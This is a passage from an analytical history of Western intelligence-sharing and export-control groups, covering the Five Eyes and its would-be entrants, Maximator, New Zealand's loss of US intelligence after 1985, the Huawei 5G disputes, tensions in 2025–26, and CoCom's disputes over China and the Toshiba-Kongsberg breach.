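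Obama did make a narrower commitment in January 2014, when he said that the United States would not monitor the communications of leaders of close friends and allies unless it had a compelling national security purpose. He had already assured Merkel that it was not monitoring hers. The promise did not cover the leaders' ministries, and Obama could make or withdraw it without negotiating with anyone.

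NSA and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), kept cooperating throughout. In January 2013, NSA described the BND as an important source on drug trafficking and on protecting troops in Afghanistan. BND staff translated Igbo, a Nigerian language, for NSA. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, the BND also searched satellite and internet traffic for terms that NSA supplied.

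In 2015 Germans learned that some of those search terms had been aimed at European governments and companies. The BND then stopped running the NSA's internet searches unless the Americans justified each term, which they were not ready to do. The searches resumed in early 2016 under new rules. Even a scandal of this size interrupted only one part of the exchange, and only for several months. The BND was also in a weak position to complain, because investigations showed that it had spied on allied governments too.

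A no-spy agreement would have been hard to enforce, because neither side could check compliance without learning what the other was intercepting.

### Japan and the idea of a "Six Eyes"

Japan began its bid publicly in July and August 2020, when Taro Kono, then the defence minister, told British politicians and the newspaper Nikkei that Japan could move close enough to the group for people to call it the "Six Eyes". He saw no need for a formal procedure and said Japan could simply bring its own chair to the table and ask the others to count it in.

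Kono was right that the UKUSA agreement has no known procedure for admitting new members. But that makes admission harder, because Japan has no published standard to meet and the five members have no deadline to answer. Under the early texts, at least Britain and the United States would have to consent. Australia, Canada and New Zealand would presumably also expect a say, since a new member could receive their intelligence.

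In December 2020 a bipartisan American group led by Richard Armitage and Joseph Nye, both former senior officials, called for serious efforts towards a Six Eyes network that would include Japan. In 2021 a House subcommittee wanted the intelligence agencies to report on the benefits and risks of widening the circle to Japan, South Korea, India and Germany, but no invitation followed.

The main doubt was whether Japan could keep secrets. Until 2014 it had no comprehensive law on state secrets. The Specially Designated Secrets Act, which took effect that December, set prison terms of up to ten years for leaks about defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. Nearly everyone cleared under it was a public official. A Japanese engineer working on an advanced chip or satellite often had no clearance that a foreign government would recognise, and could be shut out of meetings with allied firms.

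The Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information, which passed in May 2024 and came into force on 16 May 2025, has filled part of this gap. It covers information about infrastructure and supply chains whose disclosure would harm national security. Company employees can obtain clearances after checks that include their finances, criminal records, drug and alcohol use and foreign ties. Leaks carry up to five years in prison. The law mostly concerns information below the level of the 2013 act, so it helps industrial cooperation more than the exchange of intercepts.

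Cyber defence was arguably a bigger problem, because a clearance system does not help if a hostile service can read the network. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that NSA had discovered Chinese military hackers deep inside Japan's classified defence networks in 2020, the year of Kono's proposal. NSA's director flew to Tokyo to warn the government, and American officials were still dissatisfied with its response a year later. In May 2025 Japan passed another law that lets the government monitor some internet traffic for signs of attack and disable hostile servers. These powers are taking effect in stages up to 2027.

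Japan reportedly declined to join the Pacific branch of the SIGINT Seniors because it feared its participation would become public. Kono's openness seven years after Snowden was therefore a considerable change, caused largely by China's growing power.

As of 2026 Japan remains a third party. The coalition agreement under which Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025 promised a national intelligence bureau, a foreign intelligence service and legislation against espionage. These would give allies clearer counterparts in Tokyo and remove some of their objections. Meanwhile Japan has built up access one country at a time, through agreements on protecting classified information with the United States, Australia, Britain and, in 2025, Canada. These agreements do not oblige anyone to share a particular document, but they make sharing possible without the risks of giving Japan access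 to everything.

### Maximator

Some European countries responded to being outside the Five Eyes by creating their own group. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) revealed an alliance that Denmark had initiated in 1976 with Sweden and West Germany. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1984. The members named the alliance Maximator, after a Munich beer. They cooperated on intercepting satellite communications and breaking codes, the same core work as the Five Eyes. *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) describes a BND employee's handwritten note, which is some separate evidence of the group.

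Maximator was as exclusive as the Five Eyes. France had to ask to join, and Germany strongly supported it. According to Jacobs, the members turned down other countries, including Norway, Spain and Italy. *De Standaard*'s *De spionnenclub waar Belgie niet bij mag* ("The spy club Belgium is not allowed to join", 2020) reported that Belgium was excluded too. All four countries that were kept out belong to the Fourteen Eyes, so they found it easier to enter the NSA's forum than a European one. The difference makes sense if the Fourteen Eyes mainly exchanged intelligence on shared targets while Maximator's members also discussed how to break codes, because a leak about methods can end every member's access.

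The small group stayed secret for 44 years, until Jacobs's article, and does not appear in any of the NSA documents published from Snowden's collection.

Maximator was not a complete substitute for the Five Eyes, however, because some of its best material depended on the United States. The Economist's *To your good stealth* explains that the BND and the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. Germany told its Maximator partners about the machines' weaknesses without revealing how it knew. The partners still needed skill to intercept and decrypt messages themselves, but they might not have known where to begin without Crypto AG.

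Members of the Maximator alliance still worked with the Five Eyes. During the Falklands War in 1982, Dutch codebreakers helped Britain's GCHQ read Argentine messages. All five Maximator countries were later third parties of the NSA and members of SIGINT Seniors Europe. The skills they had developed together gave each country more to offer in its own bilateral exchange with Washington.

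## What happens when a member breaks ranks: New Zealand and Huawei

Full membership of the Five Eyes is hard to obtain, but it has also proved hard to lose, and all five members are still in the group despite several disputes. New Zealand lost much of its American intelligence in 1985 after refusing a visit by a US warship, and took about 25 years to get it all back. In 2019 and 2020 the United States threatened to share less with Britain if Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, helped to build its 5G mobile networks. Since 2025 the members have quarrelled over Canada, Ukraine and American attacks on suspected drug boats.

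### The USS Buchanan and the end of the ANZUS guarantee

David Lange's Labour government won office in 1984 on a promise to make New Zealand nuclear-free. According to Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, many New Zealanders, perhaps most, wanted this and also wanted to stay in ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty with Australia and the United States. The two aims conflicted because the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. When the United States asked early in 1985 to send the USS Buchanan, a conventionally powered destroyer, the government declined because the ship might be capable of carrying nuclear weapons.

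In February 1985 the United States cut off military intelligence, training and exercises with New Zealand's forces, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New Zealand military says defense rift with US hurts* reported the following year. In December 1985 Lange introduced a bill to put his policy into law. The State Department warned that Washington would almost certainly cut New Zealand out of ANZUS if the bill passed, according to a newspaper report that month in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

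The United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand in August 1986, according to the Monitor's report from that October, although ADST, which records the recollections of American diplomats, gives the date as 17 September. New Zealand's parliament did not pass the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act until June 1987, so accounts that treat the suspension as a response to the act are wrong about the order. The act bans nuclear-powered ships. It also lets the prime minister admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons, so the visiting navy does not have to declare anything.

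The Americans were thinking mainly of their other allies. One defence official said in the December 1985 report that the United States did not need New Zealand's four frigates but wanted "to remind allies that a treaty is a treaty". The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific* argued that such policies would spread unless Washington showed that they would not work in New Zealand.

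### Which intelligence the United States cut

Press reports from 1985 differ on how much intelligence New Zealand lost. Time's *A Rise in the Temperature* listed "some intelligence sharing" among the cuts, while the report in Papers Past described a complete halt. Filer's *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (2019) gives a more precise account, based on papers from the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, including a draft history by its first director, Colin Hanson.

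Filer found that the United States greatly reduced New Zealand's access to signals intelligence but did not end the relationship. Citing a 2014 thesis by Alexandra Neems, he adds that NSA asked the other three members to remove American content from whatever they gave New Zealand. Without this step the cut might have achieved little, because New Zealand had dealt with American signals agencies through Australia and Britain for three decades and had direct relations with NSA only from 1980.

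| Flow | After February 1985 |
|---|---|
| US military intelligence for New Zealand's forces | Cut off |
| US signals intelligence for the GCSB | Greatly reduced |
| US material in reports from Australia, Britain and Canada | Removed at NSA's request, according to Neems' sources |
| The other partners' own material | Apparently continued, since the request concerned only American content |
| New Zealand's intercepts for its partners | Continued |

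New Zealand kept collecting intelligence for the group. The GCSB intercepted 165,174 messages in 1985–86, from French, Soviet, Japanese, Vietnamese and many other targets, and shared intercepts with its allies even where New Zealand had little interest in them. It could also still ask NSA for help. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in July 1985, five months into the dispute, the GCSB asked both NSA and GCHQ to monitor certain telephone lines in Paris. Filer does not report the result.

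Hanson recalled "powerful voices in Washington" calling for a complete break. Lieutenant General Lincoln Faurer, the NSA's director, argued against them because he did not want to damage the arrangements among the five countries. Lange may not have understood what was at stake. In a foreword to Nicky Hager's 1996 book *Secret Power*, he wrote that he had not known how closely the GCSB was integrated into an international network.

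The reduced exchange still harmed New Zealand. Its military chiefs made their concerns public in 1986, and the GCSB acknowledged that it could not manage alone if it lost all American help with collection. The government gave the bureau more money and staff, and in 1987 it decided to build a satellite interception station at Waihopai, partly to depend less on other countries' intelligence. The station opened in September 1989 and gave New Zealand more to offer its partners, so the American cuts indirectly strengthened the group's collection.

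Some military contacts survived too. In October 1989, Wilson's *U.S. links continue* reported that declassified American papers showed low-level cooperation, including routine use of communications facilities at Christchurch that served the US Antarctic programme.

The two countries repaired relations slowly. The United States resumed high-level contacts in 1994, and New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001. The two countries fully restored intelligence cooperation in August 2009, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable. In November 2010 they signed the Wellington Declaration, which established a new strategic partnership.

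New Zealand never repealed its nuclear-free law, so if the punishment was meant to change its policy, it failed. The punishment may have discouraged other allies from passing similar laws, but that is hard to establish because most of them had stronger reasons than New Zealand to want American protection.

### Core and edge in a 5G network

The dispute over Huawei was about protecting secrets as well as loyalty to an ally. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. American officials feared that Beijing could order Huawei to spy through its equipment or shut the equipment down. Britain shared some of these concerns but thought it could contain the risk by restricting where operators used the equipment.

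A phone connects by radio to a nearby base station, which is part of the access network, or edge. The base station passes traffic to the core, which identifies subscribers, routes their calls and data, and tracks their location. Someone who controls one base station can affect the traffic in its area, while someone who controls the core may be able to monitor or disable service across the whole country.

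In older networks, the core usually runs on specialised equipment at a few well-protected sites. In a 5G network, many core functions run as software on ordinary servers, and operators can move some of them closer to users. A factory that controls robots over 5G, for example, may need a faster response than a distant data centre can provide. The network may then process sensitive data at a local site, near equipment from a supplier that the operator would never allow at a central site.

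Australia concluded that this removed the useful distinction between core and edge. In August 2018 its government barred from 5G any supplier likely to be subject to a foreign government's extrajudicial directions, which excluded the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Ministers said they had found no combination of technical controls that would reduce the risks enough.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, thought the distinction could still work if the rules applied to functions wherever they were located. An operator that moved a core function to a local site would have to keep Huawei out of that function there too. The NCSC also worried about relying on too few suppliers. Without Huawei, British operators would have depended largely on Nokia and Ericsson, and a serious flaw in one company's products could have affected much of the country.

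British officials also had unusual experience with Huawei. Since 2010 they had overseen a Huawei-funded centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined the company's products. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance that the equipment was safe to use. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state, but a hostile intelligence service can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

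Both positions were reasonable. Australia was right that software makes the boundary harder to police, especially as networks change after installation. But such a boundary may still be useful, and Britain had more equipment to replace and more experience of inspecting it.

### American threats and Britain's two decisions

In February 2019 Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, said the United States would not be able to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment in critical systems. In April Robert Strayer, a State Department official, extended the warning to Huawei equipment anywhere in a 5G network, and said the United States would have to reassess how it shared information with countries that used it.

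Britain nonetheless decided on 28 January 2020 to let Huawei into part of its 5G networks. The government barred "high-risk vendors" from the core and from sensitive sites such as nuclear facilities and military bases, and capped their share of the access network at 35%. The cap was meant to keep the country from depending on Huawei while leaving operators a third major supplier. Ministers said the decision would not affect the separate, highly secure networks that carried intelligence between the Five Eyes.

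Two days later in London, Pompeo said the Five Eyes relationship would remain strong but the United States would send its secrets only over networks it trusted. That made a compromise possible, because Britain did not intend to send American intercepts over a commercial phone network. In February Richard Grenell, the US ambassador to Germany, repeated the broader threat and said President Donald Trump had asked him to. No cut in sharing with Britain over the January decision has become public.

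In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei. It had already restricted American firms' sales to the company, but Huawei could still design its own chips and have them made abroad. A new version of the foreign direct product rule required foreign factories to get an American licence to make those chips with US technology. Nearly all advanced chipmakers used such technology, so Huawei faced losing its suppliers.

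The NCSC reviewed its advice and concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips and tools. The NCSC's inspectors knew the existing products well enough to manage their faults, but would have little basis for judging the replacements. On 14 July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, estimated that the January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

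The sanctions probably did more than the threat to change British policy. Britain had heard the threat for a year before it decided in January to allow Huawei anyway. The threat hardly changed between January and July, but the sanctions undermined the technical case for using Huawei. The July decision also left Huawei's older 2G, 3G and 4G equipment in place, which fits the NCSC's reasoning about future products better than a general American demand to remove the company.

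But the sanctions do not fully explain the reversal. Operators also had to remove the 5G equipment already in British networks, which Huawei had made before the new rule. Domestic politics had changed too. In March 2020, 38 Conservative MPs rebelled over Huawei and cut the government's majority on the issue to 24. The pandemic and Beijing's new security law for Hong Kong then hardened opinion against China. American warnings helped the rebels make their case, so the threat may have worked indirectly. The sanctions gave ministers a reason to change course without admitting that the January policy had been wrong or that they had given in.

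The other two members took different routes. In November 2018 New Zealand's GCSB told the operator Spark that its plan to use Huawei's 5G equipment posed significant national security risks. That blocked the proposal, but New Zealand did not ban the company by name and continued to judge plans case by case. Canada did not announce a ban on Huawei and ZTE until May 2022. Operators were to remove the two companies' 5G equipment by June 2024 and their 4G equipment by the end of 2027. Two of Canada's largest operators, Bell and Telus, had already chosen Ericsson and Nokia in 2020. Canada had a strong reason to wait, because China detained two Canadians from December 2018 to September 2021 after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at America's request. There is no public evidence that Canada lost intelligence during the delay.

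### The disputes of 2025–26

The first public reports that a member might be expelled came in early 2025. In February the Financial Times reported that Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, was pressing for Canada's removal from the Five Eyes, which Navarro denied. In March the New York Times described a 3 February telephone call in which Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, reportedly told Canada's finance minister that Trump was considering removing Canada from the group and was reviewing NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command (Lagassé 2025, *Kicking Canada out of Five Eyes and NORAD?*). Lagassé could not tell whether these were serious plans or bluster, but advised Ottawa to assume that Trump might act on some of them.

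The United States also restricted intelligence sharing related to Ukraine in 2025. In March it stopped giving intelligence to Ukraine itself for about a week. The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* (2025) cites a CBS report of 21 August that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, barred American agencies on 20 July from sharing information about the Russian–Ukrainian peace talks with the other Five Eyes members. Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025) adds that the order did not cover operational military intelligence, including what the United States gave Ukraine's forces. The order applied to all four partners, so it protected an American negotiating position rather than punishing any one of them.

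In October 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026) reported, citing CNN, that Washington had told Kyiv and European allies it might suspend intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped deep strikes on Russian energy sites. A week later the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied that there had been any pause, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Rubio says there was no US pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2026). Such threats matter to Britain because originator control lets Washington stop it from passing American material to Kyiv.

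Bertrand (2025), in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, reported for CNN on 11 November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean more than a month earlier. For years Britain had helped the US Coast Guard find such boats, board them and arrest their crews. In September 2025 the American military began destroying the boats instead, and it had killed 76 people by the time of the report. Bertrand's sources said British officials considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit. Canada kept working with the Coast Guard but told Washington not to use its intelligence to select targets.

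Rubio called the account of Britain's decision a "false story", according to Reuters' *Rubio denies reporting that UK cut off intel sharing over boat strikes*. The British government declined to comment on intelligence matters, but Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* (2025) notes that Downing Street did not deny the report. Britain seems likely to have suspended some intelligence sharing, given the detail in Bertrand's account and the lack of a denial.

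The suspension was narrow and did not stop the campaign. American officials said losing the British material would not seriously undercut their operations, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. Colombia, which announced its own suspension, mattered far more because it had supplied about 85% of the American task force's usable intelligence. By late August 2026 the United States had killed at least 227 people in 68 strikes, according to AP's *US military says it killed four in strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat* (2026). British personnel had served on American warships in the Caribbean during the campaign, according to defence ministry records cited in Overton's *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes* (2026).

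Third parties can limit their sharing too. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, wrote to Gabbard on 20 November to ask about the British and Colombian reports and about the Netherlands. The heads of the Dutch intelligence services had said publicly that they were sharing less with the United States, including on Russia, and one cited concerns about politicisation and human rights.

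Canada's position worsened again in November 2026. The Washington Post's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026) reported that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had restricted military contacts with Canada. A Pentagon spokesman said the order would not affect defence intelligence sharing or NORAD. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said it mainly concerned informal and social contacts. An official from a Five Eyes country told the newspaper that American officials had given no formal notice of a change but had shared less over the past year "across a number of platforms".

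If that official is right, the decline may not be a deliberate policy towards allies. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) described similar delays within the US government, caused partly by a feud between Gabbard's office and the CIA that still had effects after she resigned in June 2026. Agencies that produce fewer joint assessments for their own president presumably have fewer to share with Australia or Canada.

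Canada was still taking part that August, when security ministers from all five countries met in Sydney, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime* (2026).

### Why members are downgraded and not expelled

The few cases suggest that the Five Eyes reduce a member's access instead of expelling it. New Zealand lost much of the material it received from the United States but remained a member. Australia lost access to American secrets in 1948, before it was formally a member. Washington threatened Britain and Canada over Huawei but apparently never carried out the threats. When New Zealand's foreign minister said in 2021 that she was uncomfortable with expanding the group's remit, her country received criticism but no known penalty.

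The United States cannot expel a member by itself. The published early agreements contain no procedure for expulsion, and agencies exchange much of the intelligence directly in pairs. Washington could stop supplying Canada and ask the others to remove American material from what they share, as it reportedly did with New Zealand in 1985, but Britain and Australia could keep sharing their own. A member cut off this way could keep its formal status but would lose much of the value of membership, because the United States supplies so much of the intelligence.

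The members also depend on one another's work. Faurer defended even the smallest contributor, New Zealand, because he was concerned about the arrangements among all five. Removing one agency would mean reassigning its targets, changing shared systems and finding other sites. Canada would be harder to replace than New Zealand because it shares the defence of North America with the United States.

Originator control makes expulsion less necessary. An agency can withhold intelligence on one subject, as Gabbard did with the peace talks and Britain reportedly did with drug boats, and keep sharing the rest. It can also resume sharing on that subject without negotiating a country's readmission. A member that keeps some access has more reason than an expelled one to keep contributing and to protect the secrets it already holds.

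These reasons apply less well outside intelligence. The United States suspended its whole ANZUS security guarantee to New Zealand, while the two countries' signals agencies kept working together. No Five Eyes government has been caught deliberately passing the group's secrets to an adversary, which would be the strongest ground for expulsion. Secrecy may also hide deeper cuts in access than those on record, since a country has little reason to publicise such a loss.

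## CoCom: a Western export-control group and the dispute over China

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was a group of Western states that agreed on what their firms could not sell to communist countries. It operated in Paris from 1950 to 1994. It needed the main suppliers of advanced goods to join, including several that wanted to trade with the communist bloc, so it had more members than the Five Eyes and required less of each.

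### Who joined

The United States, Britain and France agreed on the general policy in the late 1940s and then secretly approached other European governments. Several doubted that the embargo was legal, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

| Date of entry | Members |
|---|---|
| January 1950 | United States, Britain, France, Italy, Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg |
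| Early 1950 | Norway, Denmark, Canada, West Germany |
| 1952 | Portugal |
| 1952 or 1953 | Japan |
| 1953 | Greece, Turkey |
| 1985 | Spain |
| April 1989 | Australia |

The OTA says Japan joined in 1953, while many histories give September 1952. Spain is usually said to have joined in 1985, which is consistent with a September 1987 statement in which President Ronald Reagan put the membership at 16 (Reagan Library, 1987). The date for Australia, the last country to join, comes from Mastanduno, a political scientist who has written a history of CoCom.

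By then every NATO member except Iceland belonged. Iceland made almost nothing on CoCom's lists, so admitting it would have added a veto and hardly any supply to control. That is a likelier reason for its absence than the OTA's explanation, a wish to protect its neutrality, because Iceland was a founding member of NATO. Iceland also relied on the Soviet Union from 1953 to buy its fish and sell it oil.

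American aid helped to hold the group together at first. In 1949 Western Europe received about $6.3 billion from the United States, while its trade with Eastern Europe was only $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but it never used the act to cut off aid. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the threat was much weaker.

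### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom had no treaty, and its members were not legally bound by its decisions, which each government enforced through its own export laws. This informality made membership easier for governments that would have struggled to defend the embargo at home. West German officials told the OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because France would refuse to acknowledge it publicly. Italian officials were even more reticent, perhaps because the Italian Communist Party had just won nearly a third of the vote.

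The members kept three secret lists, covering munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods with possible military uses. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which had three levels of control. Members agreed to embargo goods on International List I, limit sales of those on List II to fixed quantities, and monitor how buyers used those on List III. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

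A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week, and one objection was enough to block a sale. In 1977 they rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those. American exporters accounted for 419 of that year's requests, largely because they led the world in computers.

Delay drew more complaints than refusal. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days but allowed extensions, and the United States missed the deadlines more often than any other member. Some allies suspected it of holding up their sales to help American firms. French officials thought other members also blocked products until their own companies could make them.

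A government could also overrule CoCom by declaring that an export was in its national interest. An American official estimated that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

### Japan's entry and the China differential

During the Korean War, CoCom's members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, a gap that became known as the China differential. It covered a special China list as well as Lists II and III, according to the CIA's *Part B Individual Items on Chincom Differential Trade Control Lists*. A machine that a British firm could sell to Moscow within a quota might therefore be under embargo for Beijing.

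These controls would have been much weaker without Japan, which regained its independence in April 1952. In a State Department memorandum, *Murphy's views on COCOM Membership for Japan*, Hope (1952) called Japan the only real industrial supplier to China in the Far East. He favoured admitting Japan to CoCom, partly because its main competitors for Asian trade were already members. Some of his colleagues objected that CoCom was becoming a European club tied to NATO. Other officials hoped that a separate Pacific group would accept stricter controls than the Europeans would.

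That July, Washington initially proposed a separate Far East committee, while Britain, backed by France and Canada, wanted Japan to join the existing structure (McClurkin 1952, *Japanese Export Controls*). The compromise gave Japan a seat in Paris and created a China Committee, ChinCom, alongside CoCom.

Japan accepted stricter terms than the Europeans had. In a secret agreement of 5 September 1952, it promised the United States that it would embargo sales to China of everything on the international lists and the American security lists, as well as further items to be negotiated. Acheson (1952), in *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that only the United States, Canada, South Korea and Nationalist China had stricter controls than Japan.

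American officials saw that admitting Japan would make these terms harder to maintain. One warned that Japan would see the Europeans' looser lists once it joined CoCom, according to the State Department's *Notes of the Secretary of State's Staff Meeting*. Japan soon asked for relief, and in August 1953 Washington agreed to adjust the bilateral list, as the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Japan* (1953) records. By April 1956 Japan had asked several more times for looser controls on trade with China.

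### Britain's break in 1957

The differential became harder to defend after the Korean armistice of 1953. In 1954 CoCom cut its embargo list for the Soviet bloc from 265 items to 170 but kept its China controls in place, so the gap widened. China could also buy some of the banned goods through the Soviet Union, so Western exporters lost direct sales for little gain in security.

British firms wanted those sales. In May 1957 a member of Parliament said that China had a surplus of about £70 million with the sterling area and asked how the government would use it, according to Hansard (1957), the parliamentary record. Britain had been discussing the issue with its allies for more than three years. After three more weeks of talks in ChinCom, the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament on 30 May that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard (1957)).

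Britain stayed in CoCom and kept denying China the goods that members also denied to the Soviet Union. Of the goods embargoed only for China, some moved to quotas or monitoring and the rest became free to sell. Most of the other members, including Japan, followed, as Lloyd had expected. The United States kept its own near-total embargo on China until 1971.

The episode exposed a weakness in CoCom's consensus rule. The United States could block any agreement to relax the China list, but it could not make Britain enforce the list. Britain made its own machinery and could sell it without American help.

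### From stricter to more lenient treatment of China

The members introduced a second differential in 1968–69, mainly to hinder China's nuclear weapons programme. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), which draws on Japanese, American, Chinese and European archives, describes how they simplified licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China. The members soon began to undo the differential. They formally abolished ChinCom in January 1972 on a Japanese proposal, and by March 1975 the differential applied only to computers.

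Commercial rivalry drove much of this change. In March 1972 the State Department concluded that the differential hurt American companies more than their competitors, because the most advanced products were the most likely to fall under the embargo. That year France sold China missile-tracking equipment through a Swiss subsidiary, bypassing CoCom.

CoCom still gave Washington considerable power over individual sales. In 1975 the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American firm, applied to sell China a large computer, the Cyber 172, for oil exploration. France pressed for approval, but the United States wanted safeguards against military use, and China refused the usual inspections. Control Data arranged to keep a technician at the site for 18 months. The United States withdrew its objection in October 1976, and the computer arrived in China in 1979, more than four years after the application.

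American policy then shifted in China's favour. In August 1979 the Carter administration told Chinese leaders that it would ease controls, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December it proposed special treatment for China in CoCom. The other members broadly agreed in April 1980. In 1985 they formalised the preference with the "China Green Line", a set of technical thresholds that let China buy more advanced goods without CoCom's review than the Soviet bloc could (National Academies, *Finding Common Ground*, 1991).

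West German officials had warned in 1979 that such a preference might break up CoCom, because they thought the group depended on treating all communist countries alike. CoCom survived, probably because the change allowed members to sell more. By contrast, in 1957 the United States had asked its allies to keep giving up sales for a policy they no longer supported.

### How neutral states cooperated

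Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland stayed out of CoCom to preserve their neutrality. Sweden and Switzerland were a particular concern because they could supply some of the goods on CoCom's lists. Both cooperated informally. According to the OTA, they did not want a sale to cause a serious confrontation with CoCom's members, but they did not want a formal arrangement either.

Washington could influence the neutrals because their firms needed American technology. US law still controlled many American goods after export, so a Swiss company that bought a controlled American computer needed a US licence to resell it to Poland. Early in the Cold War, the United States also required the Swiss government to guarantee that certain imports would not go on to the Soviet bloc. A screening committee in Vienna had to approve American exports to Austria, according to a declassified paper released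 by the CIA.

In the 1980s CoCom adopted a more systematic approach. It asked non-members to verify imports, control re-exports of goods from CoCom countries, control their own exports of listed goods, allow checks on buyers, and cooperate in enforcement. The United States rewarded progress with easier licensing. By December 1990 it had granted the main benefits on these dates:

| Benefit | Austria | Finland | Sweden | Switzerland |
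|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies can buy controlled goods without individual licences | Dec 1987 | Nov 1988 | July 1987 | Aug 1987 |
| Faster licence decisions, normally within 15 days | Mar 1988 | Aug 1987 | – | Aug 1987 |
| Goods below the Green Line can be re-exported to China without US approval | Dec 1987 | Nov 1988 | – | Aug 1987 |
| Most controlled goods can be re-exported to CoCom countries without US approval | – | July 1989 | – | July 1989 |

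Switzerland and Finland therefore had nearly all the trading privileges of members, but could not vote on the lists they helped to enforce. The main exception was a planned general licence for trade among CoCom members, which the United States had not yet offered to any non-member. BIS's 2024 exemption for countries with matching controls is similar.

The United States provided almost all of the incentives. The National Academies found that most other CoCom members rarely restricted sales of listed goods to non-communist countries, so they had few privileges to offer or withhold. Some were also reluctant to negotiate because they disliked asking another state to control goods already on its territory.

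### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved companies in two member states, Japan and Norway. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to sell a Soviet trading organisation four machines for milling ships' propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and software.

Each machine was two storeys high, weighed about 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. It could control its cutting along nine axes at once, which let it make smoother, more complex blades that were quieter underwater. CoCom barred sales to the Soviet Union of machine tools with three or more independent axes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had two, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its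 controls were for two-axis machines.

After the first machines reached Leningrad in 1983, Kongsberg's employees restored them to full capability, the Christian Science Monitor reported. Toshiba Machine shipped four smaller milling machines the next year, this time describing them as drilling machines. The two contracts were worth about $28 million.

The Japanese government was slow to accept the evidence. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an account by a CIA officer, dates the first American approach to 1986. Japan rejected the allegations then, that December, and again in early 1987. It admitted a violation only between May and July 1987, after the story had reached the American press. Norway began a serious investigation a few months before Japan's admission.

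American defence officials at first said that the machines had made Soviet submarines much quieter. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American officials contradicted one another about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the work. The sale may well have helped the Soviet Navy make quiet propellers faster and in larger numbers, but the evidence does not show that it gave the Soviets the ability to make them.

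Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more in sales. A Japanese court convicted the company and two executives, and senior executives of the parent company resigned. C. Itoh, the trading house that brokered the deal, received a three-month ban on machine-tool exports to communist countries. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In August 1988 the US Congress added its own sanctions, over the Reagan administration's objections. For three years, these sanctions barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and kept the parent companies out of most US government contracts.

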